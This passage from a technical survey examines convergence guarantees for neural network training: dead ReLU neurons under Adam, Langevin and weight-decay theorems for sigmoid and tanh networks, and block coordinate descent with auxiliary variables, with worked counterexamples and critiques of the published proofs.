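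Holzmüller and Steinwart's result, discussed earlier, requires specially arranged data, but on those data training ends far above the minimum loss. The theorem of Do and colleagues covers almost any data, but the excess loss may be tiny.

Do and colleagues also mention related negative results. Jentzen and Adrian Riekert had earlier proved a similar theorem for the population loss of networks with one hidden layer, under assumptions on the target function and the input distribution. According to a separate result, the weights do not converge to any point when Adam's step sizes stay above a fixed positive value.

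### Initialisation, leaky activations and normalisation

The argument starts with neurons that are inactive at initialisation, so it depends on how the initial weights are chosen. Do and colleagues allow many distributions besides the Gaussian. By default, PyTorch draws the weights and biases of a neuron with one input uniformly between −1 and 1, and the probability that the neuron starts inactive is again 3/8. But the theorem requires that the biases not become vanishingly small relative to the weights, so it does not cover networks whose biases start at zero.

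Zero biases may help or hurt, depending on the data. If all inputs are positive numbers, a neuron with zero bias is inactive whenever its weight is negative. This happens with probability ½, so the chance that all ten neurons are active falls from 0.9 to 0.1 per cent. If the inputs are centred to have mean zero, the values w·x also average to zero over the data, so at least one is positive unless all are zero. Every neuron then starts out active on some example. For one-dimensional inputs, placing each neuron's bend between two data points has the same effect.

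Neurons can still become inactive later. A large step can push a neuron's bend beyond all the data, and Sandbrink and colleagues saw bends move beyond the data even under gradient flow. No theorem gives the probability of this for ordinary data. In deeper layers, an inactive neuron may also recover, because its inputs change as the earlier layers train.

The second step of the argument fails for leaky activations. A leaky ReLU still passes on a gradient for negative inputs, but with slope 0.01 it is 100 times smaller than for positive inputs. Plain SGD therefore moves a neuron with only negative inputs slowly, while Adam divides out the size of the gradient and can move it about as fast as any other. A follow-up, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025), covers general loss functions and neurons in any hidden layer, but assumes that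 the activation is flat on some interval. The ReLU and activations that are cut off at a maximum value meet this assumption, but the leaky ReLU, tanh and GELU do not.

Training may still fail with those activations, even though this proof does not apply to them. The bad minima that Yun and colleagues describe also exist for leaky ReLUs, and how often SGD ends in them is unknown. Positive results exist for smooth activations, but they require strong weight decay.

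Weight decay by itself does not revive an inactive ReLU neuron. It multiplies the neuron's weights and bias by the same factor at each step, so the sign of its input on every example does not change. If weight decay is not applied to the biases and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the neuron also stays inactive, because its bias is negative and its weights only shrink. Random noise added directly to the weights, as in Langevin dynamics, can revive the neuron because the noise changes weights even when their gradient is zero.

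For each neuron, batch normalisation subtracts the batch average from the input to the ReLU, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift that usually start at 1 and 0. At the start, every neuron therefore has a positive input for at least one example in each batch, unless all its inputs are equal. During training, the learned shift can still become so negative that the neuron is inactive for every example. Layer normalisation averages over the neurons of a layer for a single example. This ensures that some neuron is active for each example, but a given neuron may still be inactive for all of them.

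## Two-layer networks of any width with strong weight decay

The sigmoid and tanh, unlike the ReLU, have a positive slope everywhere. For these activations, theorems guarantee convergence to a global minimum of the loss with a weight-decay penalty, at any width and on any data. The theorems give no useful bound on the training time.

### The setting and the theorems

Gopalani and Mukherjee (2022), in *Global Convergence of SGD On Two Layer Neural Nets*, study networks with m hidden neurons and one output,

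f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

Training changes only the inner weights w, and the outer weights a stay fixed. The activation must be smooth and bounded, like the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) or tanh. The loss is half the average squared error plus (λ/2)‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all inner weights. The weight decay λ must exceed the threshold

2M²‖a‖²B²,

where M is the steepest slope of the activation and B is the length of the longest input. The sigmoid has M = ¼, so its threshold is 0.125 when ‖a‖B = 1. For tanh, M = 1 and the threshold is 2. Neither the width nor the number of examples appears in the formula.

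Under these conditions, SGD with a constant step size proportional to ε brings the expected loss within ε of its global minimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. The starting weights must come from a suitable distribution that depends on ε.

Gopalani, Jha and Mukherjee (2023), in *Global Convergence of SGD For Logistic Loss on Two Layer Neural Nets*, prove the same result for classification with labels y = ±1 and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). Their threshold is a quarter as high.

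### Why noise finds the lowest point

Both proofs use a framework that Bin Shi, Weijie Su and Michael Jordan published in 2020.

1. Measure training time as the number of steps times the step size s. Over any fixed time, SGD with small steps stays close on average to gradient flow with continuous random noise of strength √s.
2. If this noisy flow runs long enough, the distribution of the weights settles into the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−2L(W)/s), where L is the penalised loss.
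3. For small s, the Gibbs distribution concentrates at the global minimum.
4. A property called the Poincaré inequality guarantees that the distribution approaches the Gibbs distribution exponentially fast, like e^(−qt) for some rate q > 0.

The one-weight loss introduced at the start illustrates the third step. Its two dips have losses of 0.19 and 0.79, so the Gibbs density is exp(1.2/s) times as high at the lower dip as at the other. This factor is 3.3 for s = 1 and about 160,000 for s = 0.1.

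The Poincaré inequality states that for every smooth function h of the weights, the variance of h under the Gibbs distribution is at most a constant C times the average of ‖∇h‖². The rate q equals s/(2C). To prove the inequality, Gopalani and Mukherjee show that the penalised loss is a Villani function, named after Cédric Villani. Such a function is smooth and grows to infinity in every direction, the integral of exp(−2L/s) is finite, and

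‖∇L‖²/s − ΔL → ∞ as ‖W‖ → ∞,

where ΔL is the sum of the second derivatives of L in each weight. Far from the origin, the pull back towards it must outweigh the curvature. For the network loss, ‖∇L‖² grows at least like λ(λ − λ_c)‖W‖², where λ_c is the threshold, while ΔL grows at most in proportion to ‖W‖. The condition therefore holds whenever λ exceeds λ_c.

This argument works for any width and any data because the condition restricts the loss only at weights far from the origin. Near the origin, the loss can have any number of bad minima. The one-weight loss is a Villani function.

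### Training time and starting weights

The rate q can be extremely small. To leave the worse dip of the one-weight loss, the noisy flow must climb a hill of height 0.72, and the average time to do so grows like exp(2 × 0.72/s). This exponential is about a million for s = 0.1 and about 10⁶² for s = 0.01. With smaller steps, the Gibbs distribution concentrates better, but the flow takes far longer to reach it.

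The SGD theorem avoids this waiting time by requiring the starting distribution of the weights to be close enough to the Gibbs distribution for the gap to close within the chosen training time. A longer training time loosens this condition but requires a smaller step size.

The measure of closeness is the integral, over all weights, of the squared starting density divided by the Gibbs density. Far from the origin, one over the Gibbs density grows like exp(λ‖W‖²/s), while the square of a Gaussian density with variance v falls like exp(−‖W‖²/v). The integral is therefore finite only if v is below s/λ. With λ = 0.125 and s = 0.001, the variance must be below 0.008, and it must shrink further as ε does. A standard Gaussian start, with variance 1, is therefore unsuitable for small steps.

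Gopalani and colleagues also give a bound for any starting point with a finite gap. It adds an error term that is proportional to the gap and decays at rate q. The bound becomes informative only after a time much longer than 1/q.

### How much the penalty costs

For every data set, a penalty at the threshold prevents a good fit. Let e be the root-mean-square error when all inner weights are zero, so that the network outputs a constant. Let r be the root-mean-square change in the outputs when the inner weights move from zero to W.

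1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives r ≤ M‖a‖B‖W‖. With λ at or above the threshold, the penalty is therefore at least r².
2. The error is still at least e − r, so the penalised loss is at least ½(e − r)² + r². The lowest value of this expression is e²/3, at r = e/3.
3. The penalised loss with zero inner weights is e²/2, so training can lower it by at most a third.
4. If r were above 2e/3, the penalised loss would exceed e²/2. At the global minimum the average squared error is therefore at least e²/9.

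Gopalani and Mukherjee point out that the threshold can be made arbitrarily small by shrinking the outer weights. Halving them divides the threshold by four, but the inner weights must then be about twice as large to produce the same outputs. This multiplies the sum of their squares by four, so the weight decay penalty at the threshold stays about the same.

### When the penalised loss is convex

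For wide enough networks, the loss at the threshold has no bad minima. As in the argument of Geiger and colleagues, negative curvature can come only from the curvature of the network's output. For half the squared error on one example, this part of the Hessian is the error f(x) − y times the second derivatives of f, which form a separate block for each neuron. The eigenvalues of neuron j's block are at most |aⱼ|SB² in absolute value, where S is the largest second derivative of the activation (0.096 for the sigmoid).

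Suppose that all outer weights have the same size, ‖a‖/√m, and that ‖a‖B = 1. The output of a sigmoid network is then at most √m‖a‖, so if no label is larger than Y in size, the error is at most √m‖a‖ + Y. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the negative curvature is at most

0.096(1 + BY/√m).

The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction. At λ = 0.125, the total curvature is positive everywhere once √m exceeds about 3.34BY, which takes 12 neurons when BY = 1. The penalised loss is then strongly convex, so gradient descent finds its minimum from any start without added noise, as it does for the straight line. The same calculation for the logistic loss, at its own threshold λ, gives √m above about 3.08B.

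For narrower networks, the bound does not determine whether the loss is convex, and sometimes it isn't. One example is a single sigmoid neuron σ(wx) with outer weight 1 and two data points, x = 1 with label 40 and x = ½ with label −60. With λ just above 0.125, the loss has local minima at w = 1.1 and w = −5.7, and it is 0.73 lower at w = −5.7. Gradient descent from w = 0 ends at w = 1.1.

This example also shows how much the theorem depends on the starting distribution. As stated, the theorem allows a batch that contains all the data, which makes SGD ordinary gradient descent, without noise. But gradient descent from a narrow Gaussian around zero almost always ends at w = 1.1. For this neuron, a suitable starting distribution must therefore put most of its probability on starting points from which gradient descent reaches the global minimum.

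### Whether the threshold is necessary

For the sigmoid and tanh, the proof does not need the threshold on λ. Their outputs are bounded, so the gradient and curvature of the unpenalised loss are bounded too. Far from the origin, the gradient of the penalised loss is therefore close to λW, and the Villani condition holds for every positive λ. The threshold arises because Gopalani and Mukherjee bound the network's output by a quantity that grows with the weights, which is necessary for unbounded activations such as SoftPlus, a smooth version of the ReLU. For SoftPlus they prove that the continuous noisy flow converges, but convergence of SGD remains open.

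Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size*, nearly say this in their conclusion. For bounded activations, the penalised loss is the sum of a strongly convex penalty and a function with bounded slope. Known perturbation results then give the Gibbs distribution a log-Sobolev inequality, which is stronger than the Poincaré inequality, without any condition on the size of λ. Kumar and colleagues prefer the Villani route because it also covers SoftPlus and they expect it to extend to more complex models. The log-Sobolev inequality has a larger constant than the Poincaré inequality, but it usually gives faster convergence for a given constant. It is an open question which route gives the better overall bound.

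A bound on q for any λ > 0 also follows from the boundedness. Without the data, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian with variance s/(2λ). If the unpenalised loss is always between 0 and D, including the data changes the density by a factor of at most exp(2D/s) between any two points, and a classical result of Holley and Stroock gives

q ≥ λe^(−2D/s).

With D = 0.5, s = 0.01 and λ = 0.125, the bound allows 1/q to be as large as 2 × 10⁴⁴. D can grow in proportion to the width, which makes the bound even worse for wide networks. The true rate may be much higher. When the penalised loss is strongly convex, q is at least as large as the loss's lowest curvature. For all other cases, Kumar and colleagues call bounding the Poincaré constant a very challenging open problem and note that general bounds are exponential in the number of weights.

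The theorem therefore still holds for sigmoid and tanh networks with a weaker penalty. The global minimum of the penalised loss moves closer to that of the original loss, but the guaranteed training time can become extremely long.

### Langevin Monte Carlo

Kumar and colleagues study Langevin Monte Carlo, which adds the noise explicitly. Each step moves the weights against the full gradient with learning rate η, then adds Gaussian noise of variance sη to every weight. The network and thresholds are the same as before, for both the squared and the logistic loss.

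Their theorem shows that the distribution of the weights itself approaches the Gibbs distribution. The required number of steps grows at least with the cube of the number of trained weights and the square of the Poincaré constant. A network with 100 neurons and ten inputs has 1,000 trained weights, and the cube of that number is a billion.

A second theorem bounds how far the expected population loss, penalty included, is above its minimum. The bound has three terms:

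- a sampling term, which is proportional to the Poincaré constant and falls like 1/n;
- a noise term of about mds/4 times a logarithm, where d is the number of inputs;
- a term for stopping after finitely many steps.

The noise term, mds/4, grows with the number of weights, so larger networks need a smaller s to keep it small. At s = 0.0002, it is 0.05 for 1,024 weights and 5 for 100,000. A smaller s can greatly increase the Poincaré constant, and with it the number of examples and steps needed.

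This guarantee holds at any width but bounds only the penalised loss, whereas the Langevin guarantee by Tsipory and colleagues for very wide networks bounds the training loss without the penalty.

### Experiments at the threshold

Kumar and colleagues trained tanh networks with 16 to 1,024 neurons on the function 2 sin(πx) for x between −½ and ½. With ‖a‖ = 2 and B = ½, the threshold is 2, and they set λ just above it. The average training loss was 1.50 for 16 neurons and 1.56 for 1,024, and the test loss was between 1.64 and 1.69.

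These losses are close to the best the penalty allows. Since tanh has a slope of at most 1, the absolute value of the network's output at x is at most 2‖W‖·|x|. The target's absolute value is at least 4|x| on this interval, so for the small weights the penalty permits, the best output is a straight line. If the inputs are evenly spread, the penalised loss at λ = 2 is lowest for a line with slope 0.69, which the network can compute almost exactly. The line's average squared error is 1.48.

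The algorithm did what the theorem guarantees, but the resulting network is of little use. At x = ½, the line gives 0.35, while the target is 2. A network that always outputs zero has an average squared error of 2.0, compared with 0.03 for the best straight line without a penalty.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the penalty does not dominate training, because adding noise to the labels raised the final loss. But such noise raises the average squared error of every fixed function, including a constant. They also found that the popular optimiser AdamW performed about as well as Langevin Monte Carlo, both above and below the threshold.

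Gopalani and Mukherjee compared test losses over a range of widths and weight decays for sigmoid networks with ‖a‖B = 1. Above the threshold of 0.125, the test loss was only mildly worse than with weight decays up to four orders of magnitude smaller. In one of their two data sets, each input has 20 coordinates between 0 and 1, and the label is sin(π‖x‖²/20) plus noise of variance 0.25. The sine has a variance of only about 0.011 over these inputs, so a model that outputs the average label for every input is within 5 per cent of the best possible test loss. The comparison on this data set can therefore hardly show how much the penalty raises the test loss. The labels of the other data set come from a five-neuron network, with much less noise added.

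They also corrupted half or 90 per cent of the training labels for the same sine function and trained networks with 10 and 50 neurons. The loss on clean test data rose with the share of corrupted labels at both λ = 0.013 and λ = 0.13, so the labels still influenced the fit at the higher λ. SGD also converged in these runs, although the starting weights did not come from the theorem's distribution.

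### Small steps in function space

*Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (May 2026) proves a theorem that avoids weight decay by changing the training algorithm to a minimising-movement scheme. The paper uses the fact that the squared loss is convex in the network's outputs, although not in its weights.

1. At each outer step, it looks for weights that minimise the loss plus 1/(2τ) times the average squared change in the outputs. The second term keeps the new outputs close to the old ones when τ is small.
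2. If the network could produce any outputs, each step would move them a fraction τ/(1 + τ) of the way to the targets.
3. An inner loop solves this problem approximately with a Gauss–Newton method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian.

Unlike the matrix JJᵀ in the proofs for wide networks, JᵀJ has one row and column per parameter, so it can be invertible only if the network has at most as many parameters as equations. The scheme therefore suits under-parameterised networks of a fixed size.

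The theorem shows that the outputs end within a distance of order δ of the global minimum. It assumes locality, meaning that at every outer step at least one global minimiser of that step's problem lies near the current weights. The paper derives locality from an isolation condition, which requires that no weights outside a small ball around the current ones give almost the same outputs.

As stated, this isolation condition fails for any network with two different hidden neurons, because swapping them gives distant weights with identical outputs. In a tanh network, reversing the signs of all of one neuron's weights has the same effect. The paper calls the condition plausible away from such symmetries, but the main theorem uses it directly, so a corrected version would have to treat weights related by these symmetries as equivalent. Locality could still hold, since distant copies don't rule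 out a nearby minimiser.

The theorem also assumes that the best outputs the network can reach in each step lie within about τδ/(1 + τ) of those an unrestricted step would reach. If training stalls at a bad local minimum at a distance D from the targets, the network does not move, but an unrestricted step would move the outputs by τD/(1 + τ). The assumption then holds only if δ is larger than D. The global minimum in the theorem is the minimum over all functions, which for the squared loss is the targets themselves. For a network that cannot interpolate, δ must therefore exceed the error of its best fit, and the theorem does not distinguish that fit from a bad local minimum within δ of the targets. A separate theorem, on convergence of the weights themselves, requires the starting function to be close to the minimiser.

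The experiments compared the Gauss–Newton method with standard optimisers, each solving the same sequence of outer steps with τ = 0.1. The smallest test used a network with ten tanh neurons (31 parameters) to fit x² at 256 points between −10 and 10. The table gives the final loss (half the average squared error) for this test and two others with 1,000 examples each.

| Task | Parameters | Gauss–Newton | L-BFGS | SOAP | Adam |
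|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 31 | 0.00033 | 0.0025 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Sum of ten cosines | 385 | 0.00075 | 0.00053 | 0.00035 | 0.0056 |
| California house prices | 321 | 0.0461 | 0.0427 | 0.0457 | 0.0501 |

Gauss–Newton had the lowest loss on x², but nobody knows the minimum loss for 31 parameters, so this does not show that it found the global minimum. On the other two tasks, other optimisers found weights with a lower loss, so Gauss–Newton had not reached the global minimum when the runs ended.

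The 31-parameter run also falls well outside the theorem's conditions. Gauss–Newton did keep the Jacobian from becoming singular, since its smallest singular value stayed around 0.01, whereas it fell to about 10⁻¹⁴ with the other optimisers. But the theorem also limits the loss relative to this singular value. If the Jacobian changes by at most 1 per unit of movement in the weights, even the final loss of 0.00033 requires a singular value of about 0.35. The paper presents its experiments as a test of the algorithm and states that they do not verify all the assumptions.

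## Block coordinate descent with auxiliary variables

In gradient descent, the gradient for an early layer passes through every later layer. Block coordinate descent (BCD) avoids this by treating the outputs of the hidden layers as extra unknowns. It updates one layer's weights or outputs at a time and holds everything else fixed. One theorem for BCD guarantees a training loss of practically zero for deep networks, but only on data that linear regression can fit exactly.

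### One unknown vector per layer and example

Take a network with N layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_N. For every example i and hidden layer j, BCD introduces an auxiliary vector v_{j,i}, which stands in for the layer's output. The method then minimises

F = Σᵢ ‖W_N v_{N−1,i} − yᵢ‖² + γ Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖σ(Wⱼ v_{j−1,i}) − v_{j,i}‖²,

where v_{0,i} is the input xᵢ and j runs over the hidden layers. The first sum is the error of the last layer when it reads the auxiliary vectors. The second adds a penalty of strength γ for every mismatch between an auxiliary vector and the output that the layer actually produces. When all mismatches are zero, F is the total squared error of the network.

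The auxiliary variables do not help a small network fit its data. The network with 13 parameters and three hidden neurons has 300 auxiliary variables on 100 examples. F is then a sum of 400 squares in 313 unknowns, so it still has 87 more conditions than unknowns. F can be zero only if the network fits every example exactly.

The gain is that each term of F involves only neighbouring layers. A full sweep goes from the output back to the input.

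1. Update W_N by linear least squares, so that it maps the vectors v_{N−1,i} to the targets as well as possible.
2. Update each v_{N−1,i}. The new value is a compromise between fitting the target through W_N and staying close to the output of layer N − 1.
3. Update W_{N−1}, so that layer N − 1 reproduces the new v_{N−1,i} from v_{N−2,i}.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 one layer further down, until W₁ has been fitted to the data.

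Vectors for different examples never share a term, so many processors can work on step 2 at once.

With ReLU neurons, step 3 amounts to fitting single neurons to many examples, which is NP-hard in general. A common remedy gives each layer a second set of auxiliary vectors for the inputs to the activation. The weight updates then become linear least squares problems, and the ReLU appears only in one-variable problems with simple closed-form solutions. Storing the extra vectors takes more memory.

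### From a growing penalty to a fixed one

Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang proposed this approach for networks of any depth in *Distributed optimization of deeply nested systems* (2012; conference version 2014). They alternate between updating all the weights and updating all the auxiliary vectors, and gradually increase γ towards infinity. They proved that if the mismatches must be exactly zero, the reformulated problem has the same local minima and stationary points as the original.

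According to their convergence theorem, the iterates approach a stationary point of the training loss as γ grows. Because the objective is smooth and bounded below, they conclude that the iterates have a limit. But the earlier example e^(−w) has both properties, and the descent iterates on it have no limit. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that every limit point is stationary.

The method was tested on an under-parameterised network that compresses and reconstructs 5,000 images of handwritten digits. The network has about 218,000 weights, and the images impose 1.28 million conditions. Each BCD iteration lowered the error much more than an iteration of SGD or conjugate gradients, especially early on. Training ran about six times as fast on 12 processors as on one.

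Ziming Zhang and Matthew Brand simplified the updates for ReLU networks in 2017. Their method uses the fact that ReLU(u) is the non-negative number closest to u. They dropped the ReLU from the mismatch terms and required the auxiliary vectors to be non-negative. The objective is then convex in each block, and existing theory gives convergence to a stationary point. However, the relaxation changes the objective. If a neuron's input is −3 and its auxiliary value is 0, the value is correct, but the penalty is 9γ instead of 0.

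In *Global Convergence of Block Coordinate Descent in Deep Learning*, Zeng, Lau and colleagues (2018) removed the need for convex blocks. Their theorem keeps γ fixed and covers networks of any size, with ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh or polynomial activations and most common losses. An extension covers residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. They use "global convergence" to mean convergence from any finite starting point, as in Zangwill's theory. The limit is a critical point of the penalised objective F, which need not be a stationary point of the training loss.

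The theorem assumes that each update solves its subproblem exactly. Most updates also include a proximal term, which is α/2 times the squared distance from the block's previous value. The unknowns must stay bounded, and weight decay on every layer is enough to ensure this.

### Why the sweeps settle down

The proof combines three facts. Let d_k be the distance the unknowns move in sweep k, F_k the objective value after sweep k, and F* the limit of the values F_k.

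1. Sweep k lowers the objective by at least a·d_k², for some a > 0. An updated block does at least as well as its old value, for which the proximal term is zero, so F must fall by at least the size of that term.
2. After sweep k, the gradient of F has length at most b·d_k. Each block's gradient was almost zero when the method updated it, and the other blocks have moved only a little since. At kinks, a subgradient replaces the gradient.
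3. Near a critical point with value F*, the gradient is at least a constant times (F − F*)^θ, for some θ below 1. This is the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality.

The inequality holds for practically every function built from polynomials, exponentials and piecewise polynomials, and so for most networks. The PL inequality for wide networks is the case θ = ½ and F* = 0. For u⁴, the gradient has length 4|u|³, so θ is ¾. The inequality does not help to find a global minimum, because F* can be the value at any critical point, including a bad local minimum.

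For a function φ(s) = C s^(1−θ) with a suitable constant C, the inequality becomes φ′(F − F*)·‖∇F‖ ≥ 1. Because φ is concave,

φ(F_k − F*) − φ(F_{k+1} − F*) ≥ φ′(F_k − F*)(F_k − F_{k+1}) ≥ a d_{k+1}²/(b d_k).

Call the left side Δ_k. Then d_{k+1}² is at most (b/a)Δ_k d_k, which implies

d_{k+1} ≤ d_k/2 + bΔ_k/(2a).

The sum of the Δ_k is finite because consecutive terms cancel. The sum of the d_k is therefore finite too, so the unknowns move a finite total distance and converge to a single point. For SGD, Davis and colleagues prove only that every limit point is critical.

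The rate follows from the first two facts alone. The squared distances add up to at most F₀/a, where F₀ is the starting value of F, so the average squared gradient over K sweeps is at most b²F₀/(aK). Guaranteeing a gradient ten times smaller at some sweep therefore takes 100 times as many sweeps. For SGD the factor is 10,000, but a BCD sweep uses all the data and solves many subproblems, so it takes far more computation than an SGD step. The rate does not bound the gap between F and its minimum.

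In one experiment by Zeng and colleagues, plain SGD failed to train a network with ten hidden layers on MNIST, while BCD reached moderate accuracy within a few epochs.

### A guarantee of almost zero loss

In October 2025, Shunta Akiyama strengthened the conclusion from a critical point to a global minimum. The theorem in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima* brings F below any chosen ε > 0, for any depth, under these assumptions:

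- The activation passes through zero, and its slope everywhere lies between two positive constants α and ℓ. The leaky ReLU qualifies, but the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh do not.
- All hidden layers have the same width r, and the network has one output.
- The n input vectors are linearly independent, so n is at most the number of inputs d.

Before training, the algorithm clips the singular values of every matrix except W₁ to between ¾ and 1¼. It sets each auxiliary vector to the true output of its layer, so all mismatches start at zero. It then repeats the following sweep, using gradient steps instead of exact minimisation.

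1. Take one step on W_N and one on each v_{N−1,i} to reduce the output error.
2. For each layer j from N − 1 down to 2, take one step on Wⱼ, then many steps on each v_{j−1,i}, until layer j maps it almost exactly to v_{j,i}.
3. Take many steps on W₁, until it maps each input almost exactly to v_{1,i}.

Each step lowers only one term of F. Changing v_{j−1,i} may create a new mismatch in the layer below, which the following steps repair.

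One of the proof's two parts shows that the output error shrinks steadily. With step size η, the step on v_{N−1,i} multiplies the error on example i by 1 − 2η‖W_N‖². Since ‖W_N‖ stays above ½, each sweep multiplies the squared error by at most e^(−η).

The other part shows that the mismatches are tiny at the end of every sweep. The matrices W₂ to W_{N−1} are square and their singular values stay between ½ and 2, so they are invertible. The activation is also invertible, so exactly one v_{j−1,i} produces any given v_{j,i}, and gradient descent approaches it exponentially fast. The necessary correction can grow by a factor of up to 2/α with each layer down, or 4 for a leaky ReLU with slope ½. In the first layer, the inputs are fixed, so the weights are adjusted instead. Each row of W₁ has d weights and must satisfy n equations, which is possible because the inputs are linearly independent.

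The number of gradient computations is of order nN·log²(1/ε), up to smaller factors. One logarithm comes from the sweeps and the other from the steps within them, so going from ε = 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ takes about four times as many gradient computations. A small F also means a small training loss here, because the matrices above the first layer are bounded. With a leaky ReLU, a mismatch can at most double in each later layer.

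### Why the theorem never applies to a small network

The first layer alone has rd weights, which is at least n, so a network that meets the assumptions is never under-parameterised. The data are also easy to fit. If the inputs are linearly independent, a linear function fits any targets exactly without a hidden layer.

The proof also relies on the first layer alone to fit the data. It lets each later weight matrix move by at most ¼ in total. Akiyama stresses that the weights can change by a constant amount, unlike in the nearly linear regime of very wide networks, but the proof would still work if the later matrices did not move at all.

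The paper sketches an extension to several outputs. If the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output, the first layer again has at least as many weights as there are conditions. If they are narrower, the targets must have low enough rank for the last layer to reproduce them exactly. A perfect fit then exists even though the network may have fewer parameters than conditions.

The main experiment used 500 examples with 600 inputs each and a network with four hidden layers of width 30. The network has about 20,700 parameters, or about 41 per example. Its loss fell steadily with the initial clipping of singular values but stalled near 10⁻³ without it. All step sizes were 1, far outside the theorem's conditions, which would require step sizes below 10⁻⁸ for the weights of the later layers.

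Akiyama remarks that for n larger than d, the algorithm remains well behaved and ends at an error of ε + δ₁, where δ₁ is the part that the first layer cannot fit. The remark gives no bound on δ₁, which could account for most of the loss in an under-parameterised network, and the argument does not compare δ₁ with the smallest loss that the network could reach.

### The ReLU version

A ReLU layer cannot produce negative numbers, so it cannot match an auxiliary vector with a negative entry. Akiyama's second algorithm therefore adds skip connections, which make layer j compute v + σ(Wⱼv), and sets negative entries of the auxiliary vectors to zero after each group of updates. The last layer stays fixed and needs both positive and negative weights, so that it can produce any target from some non-negative vector. Random Gaussian weights of width r include both signs with probability 1 − 2^(1−r),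 which is almost certain at width 30. The initial clipping brings the singular values of the middle layers to ¼ or below, and they stay at ⅓ or below throughout training. The theorem again states that F falls below any ε when the inputs are linearly independent.

The proof has a gap. It assumes that if v + σ(Wv) equals a non-negative vector, then v is itself non-negative, so that setting negative entries to zero does no harm. This can fail with just two neurons. Suppose W maps (v₁, v₂) to (v₂/3, 0) and the required output is (0, 3). The only solution is v = (−1, 3), and no non-negative v has a squared mismatch below 0.9. In the experiment, the loss fell steadily with skip connections and training failed without them, so the algorithm may well work despite the gap in the proof.

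### One input with two labels

A tiny example shows what goes wrong when no perfect fit exists. The data contain the input 1 twice, once with label 0 and once with label 2. The network multiplies the input by two positive weights, w and then c. (A leaky ReLU between them would change nothing, since it leaves positive numbers as they are.) The total squared error is (cw)² + (cw − 2)², which is never below 2 and equals 2 when cw = 1. With one auxiliary number per example, the penalised objective is

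F = (cv₁)² + (cv₂ − 2)² + γ(w − v₁)² + γ(w − v₂)².

If v₁ = 0, v₂ = 2/c and w = 1/c, the first two terms are zero and F = 2γ/c². As c grows, F falls towards zero, although the true loss stays at 2. This happens because the auxiliary variables v₁ and v₂ fit the two labels separately, and a large c makes the penalty for their difference small.

For given weights, the best choice of v₁ and v₂ gives

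F = γ/(γ + c²) × true loss.

A small F can therefore come from a good fit or just from a large c. With γ = 1, the weights c = 1 and w = 1 give F = 1 and a true loss of 2. The weights c = 1,000 and w = 0.006 give F = 0.00005 but a true loss of 52.

With γ = 1 and c, w, v₁ and v₂ all starting at 1, BCD on this problem moves away from a point where the true loss is already at its minimum. F = 2 at that point.

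| After | c | v₁ | v₂ | w | F | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sweep 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sweep 2 | 1.2 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 2.01 |

c² grows by nearly 1 in each later sweep. After 1,000 sweeps, F is about 0.002, and the true loss is again close to 2.

The two theorems fail here for different reasons. In Akiyama's algorithm the outer weight would stay below 2, so F could not fall below 2γ/(γ + 4), or 0.4 for γ = 1. The theorem of Zeng and colleagues requires bounded weights, and here they grow without limit. A small weight decay, 0.0001(c² + w²), would keep them bounded, but F would then have a minimum of 0.028 near c = 12, where the true loss is still 2.

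If both labels were the same, F could reach zero at finite weights, which would prove a perfect fit. When the minimum loss is positive, a small F does not prove a good fit. Raising γ helps for any fixed c, because the factor γ/(γ + c²) approaches 1, but for any γ, increasing c lowers F again. The remaining options are to enforce the layer constraints with multipliers, as ADMM does, or to make the penalty depend on the size of the weights.

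### Penalties that grow with the weights

Liu and Gu (2025), in *Layer Separation Deep Learning Model with Auxiliary Variables for Partial Differential Equations*, point out that when the penalties are constant, reducing the penalised loss does not guarantee a reduction in the original loss. In their networks for solving differential equations, they instead make the penalties depend on the weights.

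*A Layer Separation Optimization Framework for Cross-Entropy Training in Deep Learning* (Liu, Ng and Gu, 2026) does the same for classification. The penalty for a layer is the product of the squared sizes of all later weight matrices, because these bound how much a mismatch in that layer can change the output. In the two-label example, this rule gives γ = c². With the best auxiliary numbers, F is half the true loss for any weights and can't fall below 1.

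For the cross-entropy loss and activations with slope at most 1, they prove that the training loss is at most 2√(N − 1) times the penalised loss. This factor is 2.8 for three layers and 8.7 for twenty. If the penalised loss goes to zero, so does the training loss. But the weights that minimise the penalised loss need not minimise the training loss.

The guarantee for the algorithm itself is weaker than those for BCD with fixed penalties. Liu and colleagues show that the penalised loss never increases if the activations are smooth and bounded, the unknowns are bounded and the steps are small enough. This would also be true of a method that never updated the unknowns, so the theorem does not guarantee even convergence to a stationary point.

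The experiments include under-parameterised networks. One task was to tell whether a point in a square lies inside a circle, with 3,000 training points and tanh networks of width 10. The table gives the average training loss and accuracy over ten random starts, after 10,000 iterations.

| Layers | Parameters | Gradient descent | Layer separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 | 0.053 (99.1%) | 0.0068 (99.8%) |
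| 10 | 930 | 0.255 (84.1%) | 0.0056 (99.9%) |
| 20 | 2,030 | 0.692 (52.3%) | 0.034 (99.4%) |

A classifier that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of 0.693, so gradient descent learned almost nothing with twenty layers. However, the comparison uses plain gradient descent, while practitioners usually train such deep networks with Adam, normalisation or skip connections. The two methods also require different amounts of computation per iteration.

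The circle labels contain no noise, so a small network can bring the loss close to zero even with far fewer parameters than examples. With noisy labels, the bound is much less informative. If a three-layer network reached a penalised loss of 0.3, the theorem would guarantee only a training loss below 0.85, which is worse than guessing.

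## ADMM for deep networks

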